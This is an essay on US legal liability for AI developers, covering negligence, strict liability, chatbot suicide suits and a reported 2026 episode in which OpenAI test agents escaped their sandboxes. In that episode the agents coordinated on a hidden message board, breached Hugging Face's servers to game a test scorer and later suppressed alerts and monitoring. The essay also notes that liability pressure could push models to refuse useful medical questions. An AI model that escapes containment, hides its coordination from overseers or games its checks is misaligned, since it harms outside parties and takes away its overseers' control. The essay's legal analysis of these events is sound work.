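In an *open release*, the developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and alter the model, often for free. Outside researchers can then study it, and a few large companies have less power over the technology. But users can remove the safeguards. Under negligence law, a jury can weigh these benefits to other people against the danger. This matters to Ramakrishnan because general-purpose technologies tend to benefit many people who never pay the developer.

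He is less definite about how far a developer should be liable for what its users do. He calls complete immunity for misuse indefensible, but leaves the proper limits for another occasion. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect American states to differ on this, as they have over whether gun makers are liable for mass shootings. The cancer patient's family could well win or lose on this point, because the seller, not the developer, set out to deceive her.

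### Two extensions of the duty

Ramakrishnan accepts that existing negligence law leaves some victims without a remedy. A careless developer might release an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer, or a chatbot that talks to a child in a sexual way and causes severe distress. Courts impose a duty to avoid purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so neither victim would have a negligence claim. The victims could have sued a human employee who did the same things, but they can't sue a model because it isn't a legal person.

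He proposes that courts recognise a duty to take care not to release a model that does what would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. The customer could then sue the developer over the fraud if she could show the developer had been careless.

His other proposal would make carelessness easier to prove. A bereaved parent may know only what the chatbot wrote, while the company holds the evidence of how it trained and tested the chatbot. A good lawyer could probably obtain that evidence, but the expense and uncertainty reduce what families can get in a settlement and may deter some from suing. Ramakrishnan would let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to commit suicide. The developer could still produce evidence that it had been careful. In a bolder version of the proposal, the developer would lose unless it proved that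 it had been careful.

In the most blatant cases, the malfunction rule would save the jury from having to weigh competing expert testimony about *P*. It would do little to help the cancer patient's family, because the model did exactly what its user asked.

### Tigers, explosives and strict liability

Someone who keeps a tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong the cage was. This is *strict liability*, which means liability without proof of carelessness. American courts apply it to keeping wild animals and to a few other abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues list what courts consider when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous, including how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is.

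Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, argues for strict liability for advanced AI, along with punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. The argument for strict liability has some force. Only a few companies build frontier models, the possible harm is very large, and reasonable care may not remove the danger, because even developers don't fully understand how their models work.

Strict liability would also deal with the unknown probability. The cancer patient's family would have to prove only that the model caused the death, not what a prudent developer would have done. The developer would have to estimate *P* before release and would pay if it guessed wrong, which seems fair, since it knows more about the model than anyone else. An English court gave a similar reason in an 1880 case that Ramakrishnan quotes, saying that "if a person uses a dangerous machine, he should pay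 for the damage". The court added that the owner shouldn't use the machine if its profits would not cover the damage.

Choi points out that this argument assumes developers know how to prevent harm at a reasonable cost. Strict liability works well if they do, because it pushes them to use that knowledge, but otherwise it only penalizes them for releasing models. He concedes that people who think AI isn't ready for release will see nothing wrong with that.

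Ramakrishnan's main objection to a general rule of strict liability is that developers would pay for all the harm their models cause but receive only part of the benefit. If a model taught programming so well that one beginner learned enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet, the developer would pay for the theft. Similarly, if people ask a model about safe doses of a common medicine, a few will use the answer to harm themselves. A developer that has to pay for that harm will train the model to refuse, although most people who ask would benefit from an answer.

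Weil replies that the government should subsidise the benefits separately and leave liability strict. This would work for a simple product, but a grant to an AI company as a whole doesn't change what the company gains by refusing the question about medicine. The subsidy would have to reward particular useful answers, and Ramakrishnan reasonably doubts that any legislature could design one.

A narrower proposal would limit strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, which would exclude the programming tutor. Ramakrishnan answers that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. On this view, the dangerous activity is firing a gun, not selling it. He also notes that the Third Restatement, an influential summary of American tort law, excludes activities in common use, and he expects dangerous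 capabilities to spread to more developers.

The argument about common use is weak, because an activity that a few dozen companies carry out is far less common than driving. The argument about sellers is stronger, but it applies only to release. A company that runs a dangerous model on its own computers is like the tiger's owner, and its extra caution doesn't deprive any patient of an answer. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for training, testing and internal use than for release. Even for those activities, a court would have to add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, which courts rarely expand, according to van der Merwe and colleagues.

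Neither kind of liability works properly when the possible harm exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 billion could spend $50 million to remove a 1 in 100 risk of a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, so skipping the precaution is clearly careless. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million, and it saves money by taking the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues give this as one reason to add regulation that applies before any harm occurs.

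### Can courts set a standard for AI?

Some people doubt that courts are ready to say what reasonable AI development is. Choi explains why, though he favours negligence liability himself. Reasonable care works well as a standard when people broadly agree about good practice, and software engineers never have. NIST, the US government's standards institute, acknowledges in its AI Risk Management Framework that there is no consensus on how to measure AI risks reliably. A jury would therefore be choosing between experts who disagree about the basics.

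Choi suggests judging developers as courts usually judge doctors, by the customs of the profession. A doctor who follows an established minority school of medicine is not negligent just because most doctors would have done something else. Developers who follow different safety methods could have the same latitude.

The natural reply, from Hand's opinion, is that a customary standard lets a trade decide for itself how careful to be. So few companies develop frontier AI that a handful could set the custom by all neglecting the same precaution. Choi answers that experts would at least have to testify in court about what the custom is, and that developers would still be liable for plainly unacceptable practices. Even doctors can't always rely on custom. In 1974, in *Helling v. Carey*, Washington's Supreme Court held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient for glaucoma, although the profession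 didn't routinely test people under 40.

Courts may also need less agreement than the sceptics assume. Hand decided only that tugs with this kind of tow needed a cheap, working radio. A jury could likewise decide that one developer should have run one inexpensive test, without saying how every company should build its models.

Courts give this kind of guidance slowly. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that parties settle the vast majority of viable claims before then. A 2030 ruling on a 2026 model might concern testing methods that developers no longer use.

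### Safety policies and voluntary standards as evidence

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what is reasonable practice. In the cancer case, the family's lawyer would call an expert to testify that a recognised standard recommends testing models for manipulation, then show that the developer ran no such test. The jury could take this as evidence of carelessness. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

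A developer that followed the standard could cite that in its defence, but it would not settle the case. In *Lees v. Carthage College* (2013), the federal appeals court in Chicago repeated that even formal industry standards don't decide whether a defendant was negligent. The strength of the defence also depends on how precise the standard is. The NIST framework leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to "human judgment", so almost any developer could claim to have followed it.

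A company's own published policy can be useful evidence too. Suppose the developer had promised to have outsiders test its models for medical manipulation, then skipped the test to meet a launch date. The jury could infer that the developer had foreseen the danger and considered the test practical. The custom of using safety glass helped prove the same two points in *Trimarco*. SB 53 makes such evidence easier to find by requiring large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

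Breaking the promise would not automatically be negligent, because a company may promise more than reasonable care requires. A company that keeps to a lax policy gets little protection from it, because even a whole trade can't set its own standard of care.

Companies know all this, and their lawyers may advise them to promise less and to word their promises more vaguely. Ramakrishnan worries that liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks at a time when everyone else depends on them to do so. In the cancer case, the developer's own test results are the family's best evidence that the death was foreseeable. A developer that had never tested would be harder to sue, unless the court treated the failure to test as the careless act. This is one reason Ramakrishnan, though he defends negligence law, thinks regulation before harm occurs is urgent.

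### The first chatbot rulings

Courts have begun to apply these ideas to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims. The judge accepted that the company could owe a duty of care, because it had released the app to the public and could foresee the danger. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

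The judge was deciding whether the case could continue, and so had to assume that the mother's allegations were true. No jury decided whether the company had been careless or had caused the death. In January 2026 news came that the company and Google, which the mother had also sued, had agreed to settle this case and four related ones. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it remains a trial judge's preliminary view.

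Ramakrishnan finds it harder than the Florida judge did to say whether an AI model is a product. He reports that no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. Choi adds that an AI company's staff keep managing the system after release, which looks more like a service. Ramakrishnan also worries that a jury applying products liability would focus on the finished model and its customers, and neglect the company's testing procedures and the people those customers might harm.

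Other suits raise the same issues. The parents of a teenager, Adam Raine, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide, and other plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company on 6 November. The plaintiff in a December 2025 case alleges that ChatGPT confirmed a man's delusion that his mother was plotting against him, and that he then killed her. That case is closer to the cancer patient's, because it raises the question of whether a developer owes a duty to someone a user harms.

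OpenAI and other developers might also invoke Section 230, a federal statute that protects online services from many claims over what their users post. Choi reports substantial doubts that it covers chatbots, since the model generates the text itself.

In 2025, California legislated on two of these points. One statute bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Choi had already thought that argument weak, because a developer that releases an unpredictable system without proper controls is responsible for doing so. Another statute lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots, so a specific rule now covers those products alongside the general duty of care.

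## The Hugging Face breach: hacking laws written for human intent

Negligence law can reach a careless developer even if no statute mentions what it did. Hacking is different because legislatures banned it by name decades ago. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to. The hacking statutes describe what the agents did, but those statutes apply to people who act intentionally or knowingly, and it is hard to find such a person here. A specific rule that names the conduct can therefore still leave a gap if it also requires a state of mind.

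### What happened in July

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Most of the damage was done by a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, another AI safety organisation.

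Each agent was supposed to work alone in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer without open access to the internet. OpenAI explains in a technical report of 26 August that it had switched off the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing dangerous hacking. The agents also ran without the system prompts and automatic review that its public products use. The company wanted to measure the models' full capabilities so that it could design safeguards before any release.

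OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on those tasks found ways to leave each other messages and to reach the internet, where some looked for help at Hugging Face. Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for other internal systems. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. They gained nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

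Accounts of how long the breach lasted differ, mainly because they count from different starting points. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) described tens of thousands of automated actions "over a weekend". OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's live systems to 11–13 July, a Saturday to a Monday. Dubach, who summarises Hugging Face's own timeline, puts the first recovered action on 9 July and the last access on 13 July, while METR and Redwood examined the whole week from 7 July. In a lawsuit, 12 May would matter more than any of these dates. OpenAI's agents left the first message for one another that day, so the company had about eight weeks to notice that its sandboxes leaked.

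Hugging Face discovered the breach before OpenAI did. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, did not yet know whose agent it was, and had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI's staff to strange activity in their own network, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

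Its staff had seen pieces of the problem much earlier:

- *Late May:* one internal team observed an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access.
- *27 June:* a monitoring tool raised an alarm. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop the run.
- *5 July:* after an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software service. They shut it down and fixed the flaws they knew about.
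- *7 July:* the hacking tests resumed. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage did not know how extensive the message board was or what it meant. METR and Redwood could not check this because their agreement with OpenAI covered the agents' behaviour but not the company's safeguards. Still, a company has little reason to invent warnings it missed, so OpenAI's list of them is probably reliable, though it may be incomplete.

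### The federal statute, clause by clause

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, protects almost any computer connected to the internet. Prosecutors can bring charges under it, and a victim who suffers damage or loss can sue. A legal analysis on Mondaq (2026), a site that publishes lawyers' articles, covers the clauses that might apply to the breach. The table below lists those clauses and adds a final one, on damage that nobody caused recklessly.

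| Clause of section 1030 | What it forbids | What is missing in the OpenAI case |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information | A person who meant to enter Hugging Face |
| (a)(4) | Accessing a computer without authorisation, with intent to defraud | A person who meant to defraud anyone |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly transmitting code and so intentionally causing damage | A person who meant to do damage |
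| (a)(5)(B) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and so recklessly causing damage | A person who meant to enter |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and so causing damage and loss | A person who meant to enter |

The recklessness clause, (a)(5)(B), seems the most promising for a prosecutor. People are reckless if they know about a serious risk and take it anyway. The Mondaq analysis argues that OpenAI may have done so by giving a very capable model hacking tasks with its safeguards deliberately off and a restricted link to the outside world. OpenAI would answer that it restricted the link to prevent such a breach, but a jury might not accept that after the alarms of June and July.

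But the clause requires both intent to gain access and recklessness about the damage. A teenager who deliberately logs in to a hospital's server to look around, and crashes it by accident, fits the clause because he meant to get in and was reckless about the damage. OpenAI's engineers may have been reckless about whether their agents would get in at all, but the clause doesn't mention recklessness about access.

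The analysis relies on two older cases, and in both the defendant intended to gain access. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. He hadn't meant to do damage, and the program needed no further instructions from him, but he had written it to enter other people's machines. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), the court let a claim proceed against Porsche, which had deliberately sent a customer's car an update that caused unintended damage. These cases help the argument against a defendant who deliberately releases a program and then denies responsibility for what it does, but OpenAI had tried to keep its program contained.

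Judges also have less freedom to extend this statute to new situations than they have with negligence law. American courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they read the statute the same way when a victim sues under it. In criminal law, permission by default is therefore close to official doctrine. An executive order of June 2026 tells the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI, including AI agents, to break into computers. The order can change which cases prosecutors bring, but they must still prove everything the statute requires.

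### Whose intent?

The clearest evidence of intent is in the agent transcripts that OpenAI published. In one, an agent notes that it is attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this is "arguably unauthorized", then returns to its goal. Another agent reasons that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and pauses. A fellow agent then posts "GO" on the message board and sets a six-minute deadline.

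Notes like these would be damning if a human suspect had written them. Fortune (2026) reports a milder impression from a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's own investigation. He thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do, fairly cautiously. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because an intruder can take care to avoid damage and still intend to enter, and the CFAA's first clause concerns entry rather than malice.

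None of this helps a prosecutor much, because nobody can put an agent on trial. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doubted that courts were ready to find intent in anything that isn't human, according to The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

The engineers who started the test are human, but they intended the agents to attack only practice targets inside the sandbox. Similarly, a boxing coach who tells a pupil to hit the bag intends a punch, but doesn't intend the pupil to hit a passer-by.

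The law sometimes treats *wilful blindness* as knowledge, which could matter for the OpenAI staff who saw the warnings and let the tests go on. American courts generally require that a person thought a fact highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it, like a courier who refuses to look inside a suspicious parcel. OpenAI's staff investigated the alarms, shut down the compromised service and reported a flaw to its maker. They also restarted the tests without understanding what the agents had built, but that looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance. Most of what they had seen concerned OpenAI's own network, so a plaintiff would need evidence, such as an email, that somebody knew the agents were getting into other people's computers.

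Ryan Calo of the University of Washington told AFP, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that a criminal case would probably fail. He said the company would have to be at least reckless, meaning that it was "substantially certain" the crime would occur and went ahead anyway. That is stricter than the usual meaning of recklessness, which requires only a serious risk. Even under the usual meaning, the prosecutor has to show that someone intended the access.

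### Why an employee would be different

Suppose an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the same exercise. The company would have to pay for the harm, however carefully it had hired, trained and instructed him. Lawyers call this rule *respondeat superior*, "let the master answer". Gabriel Weil, the legal scholar who favours strict liability for advanced AI, uses this comparison in Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?*

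The rule makes an employer liable, along with the employee, for a wrong the employee commits at work. It doesn't cover an AI agent's actions, because the agent is not a legal person and owes nobody a duty, so it can't commit a wrong in the legal sense. Hugging Face therefore has to show that OpenAI's own people were at fault, which it would not have to do if a person had made the same intrusion.

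This is hard to defend as policy. Courts hold employers liable for their staff's acts partly because employers profit from the work, direct it and can afford to pay. OpenAI chose its agents' training, task and tools, which is more control than an employer has over its staff.

Employers are not liable for everything their employees do, however. In Weil's example, a nightclub is liable if its bouncer uses too much force at the door and breaks a customer's arm, but not if he leaves his post to attack a romantic rival. Weil thinks the agents' break-in is like the first case, because they broke in to get a good score on the test OpenAI had set. He concludes that OpenAI would probably be liable if tort law applied to AI systems.

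The August reports complicate the comparison. The agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to get past the scorer, which supports Weil. But OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks and were gathering access and information for what they called the swarm. One noted that its task had been an exploit challenge and that "we've diverged". A court would have to decide whether an agent that drops its own task to help other agents with theirs is still acting within the scope of its work. Human employees who help colleagues with the employer's work usually are, so OpenAI would probably still lose.

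Bills in Rhode Island and New York would come close to this result by statute. Weil sees the same principle in both: someone should be liable when an AI system does something that would be a civil wrong if a person did it. If no user or intermediary intended the conduct or was negligent, the developer would be liable, even if it had been careful.

Without such a law, Hugging Face would have to rely mainly on negligence. Weil, writing within days of OpenAI's admission, thought that might be quite difficult, because it wasn't clear that relaxing the safeguards was unreasonable given what the company knew. It now looks as if OpenAI had more warning than was apparent then. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the August report as showing that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs. OpenAI also concludes that the guardrails in its public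 products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. It had a reason to switch off the safeguards that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement, but a monitor that only alerted staff would not necessarily have done so.

Hugging Face would have trouble recovering damages, since its main loss seems to be the cost of the clean-up and courts seldom allow negligence claims for purely financial harm. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said on 31 July that the company would not take legal action for the time being, although he wanted some way to hold companies accountable for such mistakes.

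### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

The closest appeals court ruling comes from Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity over an AI shopping assistant. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, whose assistant carries out tasks on websites for its user. According to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that the assistant was entering customers' password-protected accounts without Amazon's authorisation. A federal trial court thought Amazon was likely to win under both the CFAA and California's own hacking law, and ordered Perplexity to stop.

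On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted that order. The judges held that when a customer sends the assistant to Amazon, Perplexity has only supplied the tool, and it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

OpenAI could cite this ruling to argue that it didn't "access" Hugging Face just because its software did. But the court's reasoning depends on there being a user. The court wrote that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and relies on the user's direction, in a passage quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits. In July, nobody outside OpenAI was directing the agents. OpenAI had built them and set their task, so if whoever puts the tool to work is the one accessing the site, OpenAI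 accessed Hugging Face.

The ruling leaves the question open for other reasons too. The court was deciding who accessed the website, and a plaintiff suing OpenAI would still have to prove intent. It was reviewing a temporary order, so it asked only whether Amazon was likely to win. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that no court had faced this question before and that the judges confined their answer to the facts presented. Those facts included customers with their own Amazon accounts, whereas the agents in July used strangers' credentials.

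The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* reports that the Institute joined the American Civil Liberties Union in urging the court to reject Amazon's broader interpretation of the law. That interpretation might cover OpenAI's conduct, but it would apply equally to somebody whose browser compares prices.

### California's version, and the defence it removes

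California's computer-access law, section 502 of the Penal Code, covers more than the federal clauses on access. It applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer system or causes someone or something else to access it. A company can cause access without accessing the system itself, so a plaintiff has less need to argue that the agents' acts were OpenAI's. The plaintiff must still show that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI knew it was running agents, but whether it knew it was causing them to enter Hugging Face is the same problem discussed above.

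Another Californian provision, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code (enacted as Assembly Bill 316), has been in force since 1 January 2026. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

This removes one defence but does not create strict liability. Suppose a company's agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, and the clinic sues for negligence. The company cannot argue that the agent decided to do it by itself, but it can still argue that it tested the agent properly, that no reasonable developer would have foreseen the deletion, or that the clinic caused most of its own loss by keeping no backups. The clinic must prove carelessness and causation, as it would have in 2025. The Indian Express also reports that under the law a company can still argue that its conduct did not cause the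 injury or that others share responsibility.

Section 1714.46 helps a plaintiff even less where a statute requires knowledge. A court should reject a company's defense that its agents acted autonomously. But a company that says it didn't know what its agents were doing is denying something the plaintiff has to prove under section 502. The plaintiff might reply that this is still a defense based on autonomy, since the company didn't know precisely because the agents were acting alone. If a court accepted that reply, section 1714.46 would remove the word "knowingly" from a criminal statute, and nothing in the section's wording suggests that the legislature intended this.

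### A plaintiff that nobody hacked

On 29 September 2026 the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation in San Francisco. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he wanted "somebody" to bring a case after Hugging Face signalled that it would not sue and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).

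LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502 by causing access to Hugging Face's systems, taking or using data from them, and introducing a "computer contaminant". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes LASST's reasoning on section 1714.46: OpenAI both developed and deployed the AI, "and it is thus responsible". For the reasons above, responsibility doesn't follow from development and deployment alone.

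The complaint also alleges that the agents knowingly accessed Hugging Face, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused this "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* (Atkins, 2026) describes the central allegation as being that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were running amok. The company's own report supports part of this. People at OpenAI knew that agents were misbehaving inside its network, and one team had seen them get out. LASST would need the company's internal messages to show that someone connected these two facts before 11 July.

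LASST also claims, without relying on the hacking law, that OpenAI acted unfairly by disabling safeguards, giving agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended, and leaving other organisations to bear the consequences. This argument is much closer to a general principle, and it avoids the problem of intent.

LASST doesn't claim to be a victim of any AI hack, so OpenAI may well argue that LASST has no right to sue. Section 502 gives a civil claim to the owner or lessee of the affected computer or data, and LASST is neither. Instead, it has sued under California's unfair competition law, which lets a plaintiff sue over a business practice that breaks another statute. A private plaintiff must still have lost money or property because of the practice. LASST says it had to "divert resources from its normal activities" to explain the incident to regulators and the public, as quoted in The Pulse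 of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*.

That theory has some support in California. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court let an association of doctors sue an insurer on the strength of staff time it had spent responding to the insurer's policy. The organisation must have an existing mission that the practice threatens, and the cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. The doctors' association did many things besides fighting that insurer. LASST exists to make technology safer through the law, so OpenAI can say that explaining a famous AI accident to regulators was its normal activity. LASST would have to show what it gave up. The same difficulty affects its use of section 1714.46, which concerns harm to the plaintiff. (California's Attorney General can sue under the unfair competition law without having lost money or property.)

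The group wants an injunction forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, and from unfair practices that threaten serious harm to the public. The first ban would achieve little by itself, because OpenAI denies knowingly doing this and could keep denying it. The second could cover how the company sets up its tests, if a judge were willing to say which practices are unfair.

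OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri called the breach a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit". As of 3 October, four days after the filing, the court had not ruled on anything, including whether LASST may sue.

### A bill about agents

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to AI agents, Graham reported on 1 October in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026). According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, an *operator* would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A *developer* would be civilly and criminally liable if it knew or had reason to know that the agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards against hacking. The federal and state attorneys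 general could also ask courts to stop an offence.

Under the bill, a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that somebody meant to enter Hugging Face, only that somebody knowingly ran the agent or had reason to know what it could do. OpenAI could hardly deny either, since it was running the agents to find out how well they could hack. The dispute would be about whether its sandbox and monitoring were reasonable.

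Hawley and Murphy evidently doubt that the present law is enough. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, reports that some experts and lawmakers want consequences for AI companies, but finds no clear-cut answer in existing law. OpenAI's lawyers could cite the bill as evidence that Congress hasn't yet covered the case, but it would be weak evidence. Members of Congress often propose laws to settle a doubt or to get attention, and courts give little weight to bills that haven't passed. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation, so this bill may not pass.

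If it does, the CFAA will have a specific rule on hacking by AI agents, but that rule will contain a general principle, because "reasonable safeguards" is the language of negligence. A jury would have to decide what a careful developer would have done after the alarm on 27 June, much as a judge once had to decide whether a careful tug owner would have supplied a radio.

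## Public nuisance and unfair competition: the suits to restrain AI development

The hacking statutes are hard to use against OpenAI because they apply only if a person meant to break in. California has two much broader laws, on unfair business practices and on public nuisance, and plaintiffs can often win under them without proving that anybody meant harm. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits used the law on unfair business practices to ask a judge to stop five AI developers from building anything more capable than the models they already had. Four days later, the state's attorney general sued OpenAI under both laws. Both suits ask a court to control what developers do next, which is usually the work of a legislature or an agency.

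### Unfair practices and public nuisances

California's Unfair Competition Law covers any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. A plaintiff needs to prove only one of the three.

Under California's Unfair Competition Law, a practice is *unlawful* if it breaks some other law. In *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, the California Attorney General's Office accused a group of distributing code for 3D-printed guns, relying on two specific sections of the Civil Code and adding a claim under the Unfair Competition Law. A practice is *fraudulent* if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove that any customer was deceived.

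*Unfair* is the catch-all, and California's appeals courts disagree about its meaning in suits by consumers or the state. Some weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. Others ask whether it goes against a policy in a particular statute or constitutional provision, and a third group borrows the test federal regulators use.

In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), a dispute about mobile phones sold below cost, the California Supreme Court distinguished practices the legislature has permitted from those it has merely failed to prohibit. A court may find a practice unfair even if no statute mentions it, but not if a statute clearly permits it.

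Under the Civil Code, a *public nuisance* is something that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the use of property, and that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the California Supreme Court held that the interference must also be substantial and unreasonable. It is substantial if ordinary people would find it seriously annoying or intolerable. To decide whether it is unreasonable, a judge mainly weighs the gravity of the harm against the social value of the conduct. A nightclub whose loudspeakers wake a street at 3 a.m. has to turn them down, but an ambulance whose siren wakes the same street does not, because the siren's social value outweighs the harm.

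*Acuna* also shows that judges can use a general principle to forbid, in advance, conduct that is otherwise lawful. The city of San Jose wanted to stop members of a gang who had taken over a neighbourhood, and the court upheld an order that they not appear together in public there, although no statute prohibits people from standing on a corner with their friends.

The Civil Code has an exception similar to the one in *Cel-Tech*: nothing that a person does under the express authority of a statute can be a nuisance. So under both laws, a developer can defend itself by citing a statute that permits what it did, but the lack of a statute forbidding it is not a complete defence. The plaintiff still has to prove that the practice was unfair or the interference unreasonable.

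### What California alleges

Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit, *People v. OpenAI*, as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. It quotes his summary of the law, which is a very broad general principle: "Don't do things that can hurt people without proper safeguards in place." In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office added that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

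The suit is mainly about testing and training rather than release. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on its public models but deliberately leaves them off during experiments, knowing that the models could act deceptively and destructively to finish a task. It also alleges that, in the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company "ignored or missed" signs that they had already escaped. Attorney General Bonta therefore calls the attack foreseeable.

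His complaint also alleges a pattern of similar intrusions, discovered later, into public information websites, a database of software code and a foreign government's health databases. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

Bonta cites OpenAI's recent admissions to argue that the danger continues. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents working inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, the company published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

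At least one detail of Bonta's account may be disproved at trial. He says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI said in its August report that a security alert on its own network led its staff to the problem. The company found out days late in either case.

### How the state pleads its two claims

The claim under the Unfair Competition Law is strongest on deception. OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure environments. The state says these assurances were misleading and that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. A judge can decide this by comparing what the company said with what it did, without needing a theory of how to develop AI safely. OpenAI could answer that some of the statements were too general for anyone to rely on.

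The state also complains that OpenAI's agents entered other people's systems without authorisation. If it has to prove this under the hacking statutes, it will face the same difficulty about knowledge as any other plaintiff. It can avoid that difficulty by arguing that the testing was unfair because OpenAI benefited from fast experiments while others paid to defend their computers.

The nuisance claim is harder to prove. First, the state has to show that the conduct affected a considerable number of people, and one company breaking into another's systems looks like a private wrong, as a burglary does. The state answers that any product or service that relies on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk next time. OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations support this argument because they suggest that the problem goes well beyond one victim.

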